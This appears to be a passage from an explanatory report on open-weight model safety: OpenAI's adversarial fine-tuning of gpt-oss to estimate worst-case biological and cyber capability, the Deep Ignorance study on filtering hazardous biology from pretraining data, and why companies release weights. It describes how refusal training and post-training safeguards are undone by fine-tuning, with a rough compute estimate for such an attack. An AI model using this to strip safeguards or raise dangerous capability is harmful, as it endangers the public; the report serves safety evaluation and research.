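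OpenAI simulated a well-equipped attacker by using reinforcement learning to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as it could. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cyberattacks, it trained the model to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment. The resulting models performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both areas. The altered gpt-oss slightly raised the biological capability available from open-weight models. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to release the weights.

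This is a much better test than counting how often the original model refuses, because refusals are easy to remove. OpenAI also had more computing power and experience than nearly any criminal group would. However, the result holds only for the training methods of 2025.

The gpt-oss licence is permissive, and the smaller model can run in 16 gigabytes of memory, so researchers can train it with modest hardware. However, OpenAI released only the finished reasoning models and not the base models. The released models are therefore a poor starting point for experiments like R1-Zero, which begins with a base model.

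### Removing hazardous knowledge from the training data

Because a little fine-tuning can often undo refusal training, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous biology in the first place. For *Deep Ignorance*, they trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data.

The filter first searched for documents containing suspicious terms. In one version, a classifier then selected which of those documents to remove, so that harmless biology documents using the same terms were kept. Because the classifier processed only part of the data, filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

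The filtered models did about as well as guessing on questions related to biological weapons, with no observed loss of general ability. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after pretraining failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. An attacker can still train for longer, and the computing would be cheap for a model of this size. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training on 300 million tokens takes about 28 hours on one A100. Finding that much suitable text may be harder than paying for the computing.

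The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might find what its developer had removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend filtering as one of several safeguards.

Filtering interferes less than the other conditions with research on training methods, which rarely needs the knowledge that filtering removes. O'Brien and colleagues also released both filtered and unfiltered models, a rare pairing, so other researchers can apply the same post-training to each and see whether the missing data changes the result.

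Filtering is much less promising for cyber skills. Dangerous biology depends partly on specialised facts that appear in a limited number of documents. To write an exploit, a model must understand code, find mistakes and reason about how a program uses memory, and a good programming assistant needs the same skills. Removing descriptions of known attacks would probably make a model less effective at attacks at first, but removing everything that helps it find flaws would also make it worse at fixing them.

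GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, which is further evidence against relying on filtered pretraining data here. Anyone with enough processors and practice environments could similarly train a filtered model to attack software.

### Whether developers will keep releasing weights

All research on open models depends on companies and institutes continuing to give away weights that are expensive to produce. The blog post *Open Weight Durability* argues that open models almost certainly don't earn back their cost. It attributes their release to heavy investment in AI, lax regulation, the prestige of openness, and OpenAI and Anthropic's lead over everyone else. A company that is behind gains attention by publishing its weights and gives up little. The post predicts that a Chinese laboratory whose models beat Claude and GPT would stop publishing its weights.

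Meta's behaviour fits this account. It promoted open weights when it was behind, and in 2026 it kept its strongest model closed. But one company is weak evidence for a general rule, and Meta may also have had safety reasons. According to the post, companies probably also have less commercial reason to release weights than they once did. Outside programmers used to improve the tools for a particular company's model, but most models now work with the same tools, so a developer benefits whether or not it releases its own weights.

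Some companies have a more durable reason to release open models. Nvidia sells processors, and every good open model gives its customers more to run on those processors. Thinking Machines Lab charges for training open models, so it benefits when strong ones exist, though according to the post, nobody yet knows whether that business can be profitable. The post suggests that robot makers could also release models to sell hardware.

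None of these reasons ensures that a company will release what post-training research needs most. A customer who wants a chatbot has no use for intermediate checkpoints or preference data, and Nvidia can sell more processors to people who run very large models than to a university training a small one.

Public and charitable money can fill part of this gap, because small models such as Olmo 3 are comparatively cheap to train. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to an Ai2-led project to build fully open models for science. Funding on that scale could keep small, well-documented models available even if every large company stopped releasing its weights. Researchers who want models the size of Muse Spark Open would still depend on companies, which may stop releasing such models once they take the lead.
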